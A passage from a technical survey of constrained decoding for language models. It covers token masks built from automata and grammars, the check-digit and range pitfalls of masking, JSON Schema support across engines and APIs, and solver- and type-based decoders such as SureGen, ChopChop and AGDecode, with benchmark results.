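| `001` | A → B → C → no transition | excluded (5001) |
| `100` | A → R1 → R0 → no transition | excluded (5100) |

Because the result depends only on the state and the token, an engine can compute the masks for all eight states before generation starts and then look them up. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* gives an efficient general method for such constraints, which include regular expressions and many JSON formats. Using states greatly reduces storage. GRID's early design would have stored a verdict for every sequence of tokens. By Arjmandi's calculation, a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens gives about 33 trillion sequences of length three, or some 400 terabytes.

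Engines save more work by storing the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens that start with the same characters share a branch. Once the automaton rejects `001`, the engine can skip every longer token that begins with it.

Nested data requires more than a finite automaton, because the engine has to track which brackets are still open. It keeps them on a stack, as a compiler's parser does. Whether `0,` is acceptable after 500 then depends on the stack, because the comma is valid only if another field can follow. GRID stores the results for tokens that stay within one unit of the grammar, and at every step it retests those that cross a boundary. By grouping tokens that must get the same result, it reduces about 25,000 tests per step to about 150.

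With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, GRID computes the median mask in 6.7 microseconds, although a mask it hasn't stored yet takes about 14 milliseconds. Arjmandi measured a 1.5% increase in time per token with a 7-billion-parameter model serving 32 requests at once. The work per token also depends on how a programmer writes the grammar. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce the same masks, but the work per token can be constant for one and grow with the square of the length written so far for the other.

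### A check digit that no longer detects errors

An automaton can also enforce the Luhn clause. Its state records how many digits the model has written and the running total modulo 10. With ten possible remainders at each of eight positions, 80 states are enough, plus one for the finished number. The Luhn rule counts from the right, but because the length is fixed at eight digits, the automaton can work from the left by doubling the first, third, fifth and seventh.

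For the customer's account, 12345674, the first seven digits lead to these remainders:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The last digit must bring the total to a multiple of 10, so it has to be 4. Because any seven digits have exactly one matching check digit, the mask allows every digit in the first seven positions and only the matching check digit in the eighth.

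Suppose the model misreads the 5 as an 8. Without the mask, it copies the remaining digits correctly and writes 12348674. The total is 36, so the final check rejects the record and the program can try again. With the mask, the remainder after seven digits is 2, so the only permitted last digit is 8. The model writes 12348678, which passes the Luhn check, and the shop sends the money to the wrong account or to one that doesn't exist.

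A check digit detects errors because it is copied from the source and the other seven digits have to match it. The mask instead computes the last digit from the other seven as the model copied them, so the final check can never fail. If the model miscopies exactly one digit, and every position is equally likely, the mask corrects the error in one case out of eight, when the wrong digit is the last. In the other seven cases it hides an error that the final check would have caught, since the Luhn rule detects every change to a single digit. The shop should therefore use the mask only to enforce the length and the use of digits, and leave the Luhn clause to the final check.

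Range limits can hide errors too. If the shop owes 6200 cents and the model starts to write that amount, the mask allows 6, 2 and 0, then blocks the second 0 and ends the number. The record now contains a valid refund of 620 cents, and the case never reaches an employee. tianpan.co's *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model would describe a speed as "fast" but the schema requires a number, so it writes 9999 or 0.

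The limit of 5000 is still worth enforcing if most refunds are valid, because it prevents retries. A program can keep some of the warning by recording how much probability the mask removed at each step. In the account example, the model presumably gave most of its probability to the digit 4. An output is worth checking if the mask forced a digit to which the model gave almost no probability.

### Why field order matters

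A mask can use only what the model has already written. In the refund record, `paid` comes before `amount`, so once the model has written 3000 for `paid`, the decoder can build a new automaton that limits `amount` to the range from 1 to 3000. The only digit this automaton allows after 300 is 0. The upper limit is always the smaller of `paid` and 5000. A single fixed automaton could enforce the same rule by storing the limit in its states, but it would need thousands of them.

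The reverse order also gives valid records, but it restricts the wrong field. Suppose the model writes an amount of 4700 first, and the order record says that the customer paid 3000. The mask for `paid` now excludes every number below 4700, so the model has to invent a payment of at least 4700. The model should therefore write the facts it copies before the decisions that depend on them. Even in the better order, an exact monitor excludes 0 from `paid`, so the model can't record that a customer paid nothing. The best solution is for the shop to look up the payment itself and set the upper limit before calling the model.

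A SQL query lists columns after `SELECT` before it names their tables after `FROM`, and it often refers to a table by a short alias that the `FROM` part defines. Suppose a company lets an employee see the column `name` in one table but not in another. When the model writes `t.name`, the decoder cannot yet determine which table `t` stands for. Arjmandi proves that no left-to-right mask based on a context-free grammar can enforce such rules for individual columns. GRID enforces the permitted commands and tables during generation, then checks the columns in the finished query. If it finds violations, it lists them for the model and allows one more attempt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of queries that ran without an error from 91.3% to 94.5%. The experiment did not include a comparison with a fresh retry, in which the model would not see the list of violations.

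In the refund record, the lines also come after the total they must add up to. But ensuring that they can still reach that total requires arithmetic, and some monitors call a solver to do it.

### Constraints from run-time data

Many useful constraints depend on data that isn't available when the grammar is written, such as the columns of a particular database or the variables a program has declared so far. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build the grammar while the model is generating and call the results decode-time grammars.

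One of their examples is TileLang, a language for programs that run on graphics processors. A small model had to write a matrix multiplication with three memory buffers, `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`, that the program had already declared. Instead, it wrote

```
T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)
```

A fixed grammar can require only that each argument be a name, so it accepts a line that passes `ictensor_q_newQ` as an argument even though no buffer has that name. Zhang and colleagues leave a slot in the grammar at each such position. When generation reaches a slot, their system looks up which names exist at that point, inserts them as the only alternatives, and compiles the result into a mask. If the model declares a new buffer, the system adds it to the list before filling the next slot. The ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the first step of an argument, while the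 slot restricted the model to declared names.

Their theorem guarantees that every name in such a slot exists, if the masking engine implements the grammar correctly and the list of names is accurate. They can't prove the assumption about the engine, so they test it. Inserting the names can also introduce errors. A vertical bar separates alternatives in grammar notation, so inserting `"A_shared" | "B_shared"` into a longer rule without parentheses would split the whole rule in two, and the grammar would accept fragments of a line. The theorem does not guarantee that the model picks the right buffer. When a slot has no candidates, the system falls back to the ordinary grammar, and the guarantee does not apply at that position.

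Zhang and colleagues also prove that no finite collection of grammars prepared in advance can always permit exactly the names a program declares. Programs can declare infinitely many sets of names, so two sets would have to share a list of permitted names. That list would include an undeclared name or omit a declared one for at least one of the two sets. Building grammars during generation reduced throughput by 11–18% compared with XGrammar, a widely used open-source engine.

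*Play by the Type Rules* uses the surrounding program to decide what a model call may return. It deals with database queries that contain questions for a language model, and it infers the type of each answer from its place in the query:

| Place in the query | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| `f() = TRUE` | true or false |
| `f() > 40` | a whole number |
| `f() BETWEEN 60.1 AND 80.3` | a decimal number |
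| `city = f()` | one of the values in the column `city` |

The last rule prevents a common mismatch between the model's spelling and the database's. When asked for the capital of the United States, a model may well answer "Washington D.C.", but if the database has "Washington DC", the comparison finds no match. The mask makes the model use the database's spelling. Earlier systems made a second model call to match the two spellings.

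But the rule assumes that the right answer is in the column. If the question asks for the capital of France and the table contains only American cities, an unconstrained model answers "Paris", and the query correctly returns no rows. Under the mask, the model has to name an American city, and the query returns unrelated rows. Adding the option "none of these" would avoid this. The refund record has the same problem if the shop restricts the account number to the accounts it has on file. This would prevent 12348678, but a customer who asks for the money to go to a new account would get it in an old one.

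### Which constraints engines and APIs enforce

Most programmers use constrained decoding through JSON Schema, and four of its keywords show how much support varies. `minimum` (with its counterpart `maximum`) sets a range, `pattern` requires a string to match a regular expression, `multipleOf` requires a number to be divisible by another, and `uniqueItems` forbids repeated entries in a list.

dottxt's *Provider Comparison* lists the support in four commercial services as of February 2026. dottxt sells one of them, and the details may have changed since.

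| | dottxt | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `pattern` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `multipleOf` | yes | partly | no | no |
| `uniqueItems` | no | no | no | no |
| Unsupported keywords | error | error in strict mode | removed, then checked afterwards | ignored |

`multipleOf` is no harder to enforce than the Luhn clause, because an automaton for multiples of 7 has to track only seven remainders. For `uniqueItems`, a monitor has to store every entry in the list so far, and the number of possible lists grows too fast for a fixed automaton.

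The last row matters most for safety. A programmer who gets an error knows that the service will not enforce the schema. According to dottxt, Anthropic's software library removes an unsupported limit from the schema, adds it to the field's description as an instruction for the model, and checks the finished answer. This is close to Flanagan's hybrid type checking. Gemini ignores unsupported keywords without a warning. A shop that relies on `pattern` in Gemini to get eight digits could receive seven, and would find out only by checking the output itself.

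If a service supports `pattern` but not `maximum`, a programmer can declare the amount as a string and express the range as a regular expression:

```
^([1-9][0-9]{0,2}|[1-4][0-9]{3}|5000)$
```

The three alternatives cover 1 to 999, 1000 to 4999, and 5000. The program converts the string to an integer afterwards. To enforce `amount ≤ paid` through a schema, a program must have the value of `paid` before the call and insert it as the maximum.

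Support also varies outside these four services. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its model services do not support `pattern` or enforce limits on length or size. vLLM, a common server for open-weight models, can use XGrammar as its engine. *STAGE* (2026) reports that this combination failed to compile 53 of 851 test schemas because they used `multipleOf`, `uniqueItems` or `format`, a keyword for standard formats such as dates.

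Even when a schema is supported, the response may not match it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* advertises "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but it also lists two exceptions. The model may refuse to answer for safety reasons, or the output may reach the token limit and break off. Neither contradicts the masking theorem, which covers only outputs that end with a permitted end token. A program has to check for both cases before it parses the text.

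### How many real schemas the engines can handle

Geng and colleagues tested how well engines handle real-world schemas, using 9,558 schemas from GitHub, Kubernetes configuration files, function calls for language models and other sources. They distinguish three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, empirical coverage if its output in the experiment is valid, and true coverage if it permits exactly the valid outputs. No finite number of samples can establish true coverage.

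The open-source engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and had one attempt per schema. Compiling a schema and generating the output could each take at most 40 seconds. These are the results from early 2025 for the collection "GitHub Hard", with 1,240 schemas:

| Engine | Accepted the schema | Valid output | Valid output among accepted schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 13% | 13% |
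| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service used its own model, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the others. It rejected most of the schemas, but its output always conformed to the ones it accepted. Outlines did badly mainly because of timeouts. On simple function calls, every engine produced valid output for at least 86% of the schemas, and even the unconstrained model reached 90%.

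Valid output is weak evidence that a mask is correct, since the model may have followed the schema without help. Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which contains valid and invalid examples for each keyword. XGrammar let invalid examples through in 38 of the suite's 45 categories, while Guidance did so in one. Guidance refused to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

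MaskBench, a later test from the developers of Guidance, also tests the masks directly, without a language model. Arjmandi ran it in July 2026 on a sample of 315 schemas, with llguidance (the engine inside current versions of Guidance), XGrammar and GRID:

| | GRID | llguidance | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemas the engine refused | 79 | 62 | 0 |
| Errors: valid example blocked | 0 | 3 | 27 |
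| Errors: invalid example allowed | 68 | 0 | 37 |

GRID's 68 errors are consistent with Arjmandi's proof that its output is always valid, because the proof covers only the grammar. The errors arise in the translation from schema to grammar, which deliberately drops some limits on values. The mask then allows the end token after a string that satisfies the grammar but violates the schema. The same can happen in any engine that ignores a schema keyword. An engine that rejects a schema is easier for a programmer to deal with than one that accepts it but enforces only part of it, because a rejection shows that the program needs another method.

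The simplest other method is to check the finished value and try again. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared the two approaches on all 9,558 schemas in late 2025. In the second and third columns, the model wrote freely, a validator checked the result, and the program retried up to five times, with fresh attempts or with the error messages in the prompt:

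| Model | Provider's constrained mode | Fresh retries | Retries with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 97% | 98% |

The models already passed on the first unconstrained attempt for 86% and 91% of the schemas. Retrying took about twice as long as the constrained mode, 3 to 4 seconds instead of just under 2. The gap in pass rates was widest for the largest GitHub schemas, where GPT-5 nano reached 9.5% in constrained mode and 92.1% with error messages.

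These results reflect the providers' engines more than constrained decoding itself. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a theoretical limit, because context-free grammars cannot express everything in JSON Schema. That limit applies to `uniqueItems`, but they also list `minimum`, `maximum` and `multipleOf`. A finite automaton can handle all three for integers, as with the refund amount, which takes eight states. Better engines could therefore close some of the gap. The benchmark also gives every schema equal weight, while many applications use small schemas like the refund record, for which the constrained modes work much better. On function calls, GPT-5 nano reached 97.0% in constrained mode and 98.8% with retries.

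A program can also combine the two methods, so that an engine error leads to a retry instead of an invalid refund. Neither method checks whether the values are correct, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores their accuracy as well as their format.

Some problems occur even when the mask is correct. JSON permits any amount of white space between its elements, and JSON Schema does not restrict it. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that engines handle this white space differently, so the same model and schema can give different outputs. An engine that permits unlimited white space also lets the model write line breaks until it reaches the length limit, because the record can still be completed after any number of them. On OpenAI's community forum, a discussion of endless line breaks in structured outputs was still active in October 2026.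 An engine can prevent this by allowing at most one space or line break between elements, which rules out some valid formatting but no values.

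## Enforcing arithmetic, types and program safety during generation

Masks for ranges, patterns and schemas are fast because an automaton or grammar mostly determines in advance which prefixes can be completed. For conditions that involve arithmetic, variable types or program behaviour, the decoder often has to check at each step whether a valid continuation exists, which can be far harder than checking a finished value.

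### Checking an answer and completing one

Suppose a model has to write two numbers p and q, both greater than 1, whose product is a given number N. Checking a finished answer takes one multiplication. For N = 8633, the answer "89, 97" passes.

An exact monitor also has to judge every prefix. It must accept the first digit 8, because 89 divides 8633, and reject the first digit 7, because no factor begins with 7. These decisions depend on the factors of N, so anyone with a fast exact monitor could use it to factor N by trying the nine possible first digits, keeping one that the monitor accepts, and moving on to the next position. Finding a factor with 300 digits would take about 3,000 of these checks. For large N, the known factoring methods for ordinary computers take far longer than a multiplication. The monitor would therefore be much too slow to run at every token, while the final check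 would still take almost no time.

Other predicates have no exact monitor. For example, a record with two fields, `program` and `steps`, might be valid if the program stops within that number of steps. A computer can check a finished record by running the program for that many steps. But when the model has written the program and not yet the number, a valid number exists if and only if the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. *ChopChop* points out that completability is undecidable in general, even for conditions that a computer can decide for each finished program.

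Limiting the output's length makes the question decidable in theory, since the decoder could try every continuation. But room for 20 more digits already allows 10²⁰ continuations.

A decoder for such a predicate needs a monitor that is too strict, one that is too lenient, or a narrower predicate that it can decide. In all three cases, a final check ensures that the returned values are valid. The choice affects how many valid outputs the decoder loses and how often it reaches a dead end.

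### Lines that sum to the amount

The clause about the refund lines is easy to enforce. Suppose the amount is 4700 and the model has written `"lines": [3200,`. The monitor calculates that 1500 cents remain, so the next line may be at most 1500, which an automaton for the range from 1 to 1500 can enforce. The monitor allows the closing bracket only when nothing remains, and another comma only when something does. The model can't reach a dead end, because a further line can always cover whatever is left. The monitor should exclude lines of 0 cents, or the model could keep adding them until it reaches the length limit.

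Extra conditions require more look-ahead. Suppose the customer bought a lamp for 3900 cents and a shade for 2300, and the shop wants one line for each item, with neither line above its item's price. The lamp's line must then be at least 2400, because the shade can account for at most 2300 of the 4700. Once the model has written 3200 for the lamp, the shade's line must be 1500.

If the shop refunds only whole items, each line must be the full price of a different item. The monitor then has to check whether some of the remaining prices add up to exactly the remaining amount. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For refunds of up to 5000 cents, the monitor can keep a table of the totals that the prices can produce, but with 30-digit amounts the table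 could become too large to store.

The condition also affects an earlier field, `amount`. No combination of 3900 and 2300 gives 4700, so an amount of 4700 would make a valid output impossible before the model wrote the first line. An exact monitor therefore has to exclude 4700 while the model is writing `amount`, leaving only 2300 and 3900.

### Asking a solver for the feasible values

A solver can do this kind of look-ahead for many conditions at once. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Previti, Vandikas and colleagues, 2026) describes SureGen, a tool that treats the output as a list of variables. Before the model writes a variable, a solver computes that variable's feasible domain, which contains every value that appears in at least one solution compatible with the values so far. For whole numbers x and y with x + y < 4, 0 < x < 5 and 0 < y < 3, the feasible domain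 of x is {1, 2}. SureGen turns the domain into a grammar, and the model picks a value under the corresponding mask. If only one value is feasible, SureGen inserts it without calling the model.

Each choice leaves at least one solution, so the method never has to backtrack, and the finished output satisfies the specification. This assumes that the solver always finds the exact domain. For the condition p·q = N, doing so would again require factoring N. The tool also requires the variables to be specified in advance, so a refund with exactly two lines fits the scheme more naturally than a list of any length.

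One of their examples is a laptop with three rules:

1. A dedicated graphics card needs an extended battery.
2. An i7 or i9 processor needs at least 16 GB of memory.
3. At least 16 GB of memory needs an extended battery.

When asked for a gaming laptop, the model chooses an i7 processor. The solver then removes 8 GB from the memory options, and the model chooses 16 GB. When the model reaches the battery, "extended" is the only option left.

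That result suits a gaming laptop, but suppose the prompt asks for a standard battery. If the model starts with an i7, the rules force an extended battery, and the output satisfies the specification but not the prompt. A second version of SureGen tries to prevent this by asking the model, before each value, whether any feasible value suits the prompt. If the answer is no, the tool excludes those values and undoes earlier choices until a solution exists again. Here it has to go back to the processor, because without the extended battery the rules allow only an i5, 8 GB and integrated graphics.

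The refund lines have the same weakness as the Luhn digit. If the model miscopies 3200 as 3500, the mask forces the second line to be 1200 and hides the error. The model might reject 1200 when SureGen queries it, because 1200 doesn't match the customer's message, but this check relies on the same model that made the mistake. SureGen also excludes rejected values permanently, so if the model rejects 1200 after one choice for the first line, 1200 stays unavailable even after a different choice that would make it correct. Previti and colleagues accept this because it limits extra model calls.

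In tests on 89 configuration and constraint problems, the version of the tool without backtracking needed fewer repeated model calls than generating whole outputs and rejecting the invalid ones. The solver added only modest delays.

### Searching for a reachable type

Programs differ from records in that their variables are not known in advance. Whether a line is acceptable depends on what earlier lines have declared. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* gives this example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

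```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` is a number, but the function `parseInt` expects a string. There are several ways to continue:

| Next characters | Result |
|---|---|
| `;` | syntax error, because a bracket is still open |
| `ber` | refers to `number`, a variable that doesn't exist |
| `()` | tries to call a number as if it were a function |
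| `, 10)` | passes a number where a string is necessary |
| `.toString()` | correct |

A grammar-based mask rules out only the first. Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote the fourth. An ordinary type checker can't be the monitor because it works only on complete programs.

The paper's decoder reads the program with an automaton that creates states as needed. Each state records the position in the grammar, the variables in scope and their types. The automaton has the prefix property, meaning that every state it can reach can lead to a complete, well-typed program. When the model reaches an argument that must be a string, the decoder tests the unfinished expression in two steps.

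The first step lists the types that the expression could have without any further operators. If the program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, the prefix `x` could become either, while `xy` can only be a string. The second step searches for a way from one of these types to the type the argument needs. It treats types as points in a graph, with an arrow wherever an operation turns a value of one type into a value of another:

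```
number  --.toString-->  function returning string  --()-->  string
```

The search finds this path, so the decoder allows the model to continue after `num`. A comma or closing bracket there would make `num` itself the argument, so the decoder excludes both.

The graph can be infinite. In TypeScript, every value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. If `f` is a function, `f.valueOf` is a function that returns a function, `f.valueOf.valueOf` adds another layer, and so on. To make sure it finishes, the search ignores types that become much more complicated than the start or the goal. Every prefix the monitor accepts can still be completed, but the monitor may block some well-typed programs that need one of the ignored types.

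Six open-weight models each wrote programs for 159 tasks from the TypeScript version of HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, with four attempts per task. The number of programs that failed to compile fell for all six. These are four of them:

| Model | Failures without constraints | With type constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 of 636 | 44 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 |
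| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 |

On average, failures fell by 75% on these tasks and by 52% on a second set. Perfectly enforcing syntax alone would have removed only 9% and 5% of failures, respectively, because most of the errors were type errors.

These results combine two methods. The prototype doesn't support all of TypeScript, so the experiment kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the others with constraints. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the second attempt. The remaining failures include programs unfinished after 300 seconds. Programs that compile can also still give wrong answers. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, a re-test, found that unconstrained decoding produced more correct programs than constrained decoding.

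The proof of the prefix property applies to a small core language, and the TypeScript version is 11,249 lines of Python, which is a lot of code to trust. Running the official compiler on the finished output removes the need to trust that code for validity, although the compiler itself has more than 427,000 lines.

### Representing every completion at once

The type-constrained decoder enforces one property. ChopChop lets a programmer supply the property as a function that removes invalid programs from a set. The set contains every program that could extend the current prefix. It is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a finite structure with loops.

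Its introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total, such as 5+7. Suppose the model has written `1+2`, and its two most probable next tokens are `+` and `2`. If it takes the plus sign, the prefix becomes `1+2+`, and the number 2 is complete. The set of all completions is

```
T = (1 + 2) + any number
  | T + any number
```

where the vertical bar means "or". The second line refers back to T, so two lines are enough to describe sums of any length. The function that requires odd numbers deletes the first line, since it contains a 2, and what remains is

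```
T = T + any odd number
```

To check whether the set is empty, ChopChop starts by assuming that it is and looks for a line that proves otherwise. The only line needs an existing member of T, and there is none, so the set is empty and the decoder excludes the plus sign.

If the model takes the token `2` instead, the prefix is `1+22`, and the last number may be complete or not:

```
S = 1 + 22
  | 1 + (22 followed by more digits)
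  | S + any number
```

The first line drops out because it contains an even number. The function keeps the numbers in the second line that end in an odd digit, such as 221. The other function, which requires an even total, keeps a sum of two parts if both parts are even or both are odd. Since 1 and 221 are both odd, the second line remains. The set is not empty, so the decoder accepts the token.

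This method is exact here because the structure only has to distinguish odd from even. It can't be exact for type safety, since the set of well-typed programs has no finite description of this kind, so ChopChop uses an over-lenient monitor. For a function call, it restricts the argument only after the model has finished writing the function's name. The decoder never excludes a well-typed program in the part of TypeScript it supports, but it can reach a dead end, a prefix that can't be completed into a well-typed program. The earlier decoder avoids dead ends but can exclude well-typed programs.

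In ChopChop's other application, a model has to rewrite an expression as an equivalent one, for example by naming its parts. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so the decoder uses a narrower predicate and accepts only expressions that a list of algebraic rules can derive from the original within a fixed budget. The rules apparently miss few equivalent expressions. Among 600 outputs from unconstrained runs, the researchers found only 8 that the rules had wrongly classed as different.

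In one run, CodeLlama-7B had to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale`. It defined `start_scaled` and `end_scaled` and ended with their difference, which leaves out the first `start`. A grammar accepts this program, but the equivalence constraint would not allow the end token there, so the model would have to continue, perhaps with `+ start`. The grammar also accepts some English sentences, because the test language writes function calls without brackets. For example, "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" is a syntactically valid series of calls to undefined functions.

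### How well ChopChop worked

The TypeScript experiment used 72 tasks that the supported part of the language can solve. Each model ran at five temperatures, where a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, for a total of 360 runs per method. A run counted as a success if the program was complete and compiled:

| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop | Earlier type-constrained decoder |
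|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 | 337 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 289 | 339 | 351 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 236 | 319 | 347 |

A grammar alone gave worse results because it covered only part of TypeScript. The models often ignored the instruction to avoid unsupported features, and the mask then blocked programs that would have compiled. The same limitation explains why ChopChop did worse than the earlier decoder, which supports more of the language. ChopChop helped most at high temperatures. For CodeLlama-7B, successes rose from 31 to 58 of 72 at the highest temperature, but only from 69 to 72 at the lowest.

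On the ten rewriting tasks, the models almost never succeeded without a constraint when the prompt asked for only the program. With the constraint, CodeLlama-7B's successes rose from 0 to 43 in 50 runs. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the unconstrained models often added explanations that made the whole output invalid. When the prompt asked for the program between markers, CodeLlama-7B's successes rose from 13 to 41.

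ChopChop added 64 to 204 milliseconds per token on the TypeScript tasks. For CodeLlama-13B, which needs about 81 milliseconds per token on the same hardware, it added 107 to 173 milliseconds, so generation took more than twice as long. Arjmandi's grammar engine caused almost no delay. ChopChop could become faster, since the prototype is largely unoptimised and spends much of its time rejecting tokens that a fast syntax filter could exclude first. About 96% of the tokens in the TypeScript outputs passed on the first try.

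Failures under the constraint often began with a decision that the model could no longer change. CodeLlama-7B, in a run constrained only by a grammar, declared `divisors` as a constant and then wrote a loop that needed to reduce it by 1. A type constraint blocks the second assignment but allows the declaration, which is valid by itself. In such cases the model usually can't recover. It fills the program with comments and white space, or it writes deeply nested arithmetic that slows the analysis until time runs out. The prefix can still be completed throughout, but the model doesn't complete it.

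All the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 34 billion parameters. ChopChop uses small models to show how much constraints can help a weak model. The results are a poor guide to how much constraints would help the strongest models of late 2026. Even without constraints, code from Qwen2.5 32B failed to compile in only 17 of 636 attempts in the HumanEval experiment, which left few compilation errors to prevent.

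### A refinement-type checker in the decoding loop

TypeScript's types can require a number but not a number between 1 and 5000. The most direct attempt to enforce refinement types during generation is *SYSERTSKITE*, a 2024 poster by Graham-Lengrand of SRI International. It proposes giving the specification to the model as a prompt and to a type checker as a refinement type. The checker reads the output token by token and uses an SMT solver to help sort the possible next tokens into "ill-typed" and "maybe". The decoder removes the ill-typed tokens and can also rank promising ones higher. Because "maybe" tokens might still fail, the poster suggests following several partial outputs at once and giving the model a new prompt if they all reach dead ends.

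The example is a sequence of 1,000 instructions that starts with x = 0. Each instruction is either `evenHash`, which crashes if x is odd, or `oddHash`, which crashes if x is even. Both replace x with a hash of x, a scrambled number that is hard to predict without computing it, and add 1 to a counter. Only one sequence brings the counter to 1,000 without a crash, and the chance of guessing it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The checker computes the hash after each instruction and excludes the next instruction that would crash.

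The example shows that a checker can do computation that the model can't do reliably. But the mask leaves only one instruction at each step, so a model that guessed at random would get the same result, and the example doesn't show that the checker and the model work well together. The difficult cases are those where many tokens are well typed and the solver has to look ahead through unfinished code.

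The poster contains no measurements, and no later results appear to be public. The abstract for the talk, *Syntax-Guided Synthesis (SyGuS) with LLM and Predicate Sub-Typing*, describes only the aim of guiding a model's output towards provably correct code. "Predicate subtyping" is another name for refinement types.

### Turning an unfinished program into logic

AGDecode, from October 2026, comes closest to the SRI design among the systems with published tests. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, use it to prevent three errors in C programs: dividing by zero, following a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), and using a variable before it has a value. Their first example contains two of them:

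```
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

`malloc` returns a null pointer if it can't allocate memory, and a caller may pass 0 for `num`. Later code can't fix either error, because the program fails before reaching it. The decoder therefore has to stop the model before it completes the last line, unless earlier code rules out both cases. For example, starting the function with `if (num == 0) return;` would make the division safe on every path that reaches it.

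The system builds a syntax tree, the nested structure of the program, and leaves a hole wherever the model has not written anything yet. It then translates each grammar rule into a logical clause about the values involved. The clause for division requires the result to equal the first value divided by the second, and the second to be nonzero. For a hole, the system adds a clause for each way the grammar could fill it. The last word may be unfinished, since `num` could still become `number`, so the clauses cover every word it could turn out to be until the next character shows that it is complete.

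The result is a set of constrained Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these facts hold, then this fact follows". A rule may depend on itself, so a finite set can describe loops and nesting of any depth. A solver decides whether the holes can be filled so that no run of the program reaches an error. If they can, the prefix is completable.

ChopChop would handle this predicate poorly because its structure would need a separate symbol for each combination of variable values. A logical clause can cover all values of `num` with a single condition such as `num ≠ 0`, but the solver may not find an answer.

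### What to do when the solver answers "unknown"

Maghera and colleagues define three modes:

| Mode | If the solver gives no answer | Resulting monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ideal | this never happens | exact |
| conservative | reject the token | over-strict |
| speculative | accept the token for now | over-lenient |

In ideal mode, the decoder accepts a prefix if and only if it can be extended to a safe program. The researchers prove this and verify the core of the proof in Rocq. The translation into logic therefore loses nothing, but no real solver can answer every question of this kind.

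Conservative mode still guarantees that every accepted prefix can be completed, provided the solver's definite answers are correct. But it can exclude valid programs. If the solver fails on every token that would continue the program safely, the decoder gets stuck even though a safe program exists.

In speculative mode, the decoder keeps generating tokens when the solver times out. Suppose the solver times out on five tokens in a row and then returns "valid" for the sixth. Each query covers the whole prefix, so this result also confirms the five earlier tokens. If the solver returns "invalid" instead, one of the earlier tokens may be at fault, in which case the decoder must go back and replace it. If the model finishes while the last query is unresolved, the program is unverified. The guarantee then requires a final check that returns the program only if the solver returns "valid". This check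 can have a longer time limit, and it is easier than the earlier queries in one respect, because a finished program has no holes.

Unlike Flanagan's hybrid type checker, speculative mode doesn't insert a run-time test where the solver gives no answer.

Maghera and colleagues tested speculative mode on 77 tasks, which they adapted from a C++ version of HumanEval. They chose tasks that involve pointers and memory, and they told the model to check every pointer before using it. The model was CodeLlama-13B, and the solver had 5 seconds per question:

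| Temperature | Questions | Valid | Invalid | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,911 | 30.6% | 46.1% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 3,602 | 30.8% | 43.9% | 25.4% |
| 0.7 | 4,291 | 39.4% | 38.9% | 21.7% |

The solver usually found errors within 1 or 2 milliseconds. Confirming that a prefix could be completed took much longer, with medians between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds. At the lowest temperature, the median was 1.8 seconds per token, so a 200-token function would take about six minutes even without timeouts.

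Timeouts depended less on the length of the program than on where the model had stopped, and most occurred in the middle of an expression. After `list[i`, the index could become `i`, `i + 1`, a reference to another list, or anything else that begins with i, and the solver has to reason about all of these. Once the model completes the statement, the solver has only one expression to check, which is simple. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking after each statement is more practical than checking after each token. A decoder that works this way must be able to discard a statement and try again.

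AGDecode can't yet do that, which made some generations fail in the experiment. When the system blocked an array access such as `arr[0]`, the model could usually continue from `arr` and write a test such as `arr == NULL` instead. When the model wrote `*arr`, which also dereferences a pointer, the system blocked the name but kept the star. The model then needed another pointer already known to be safe, and almost all of these generations failed.

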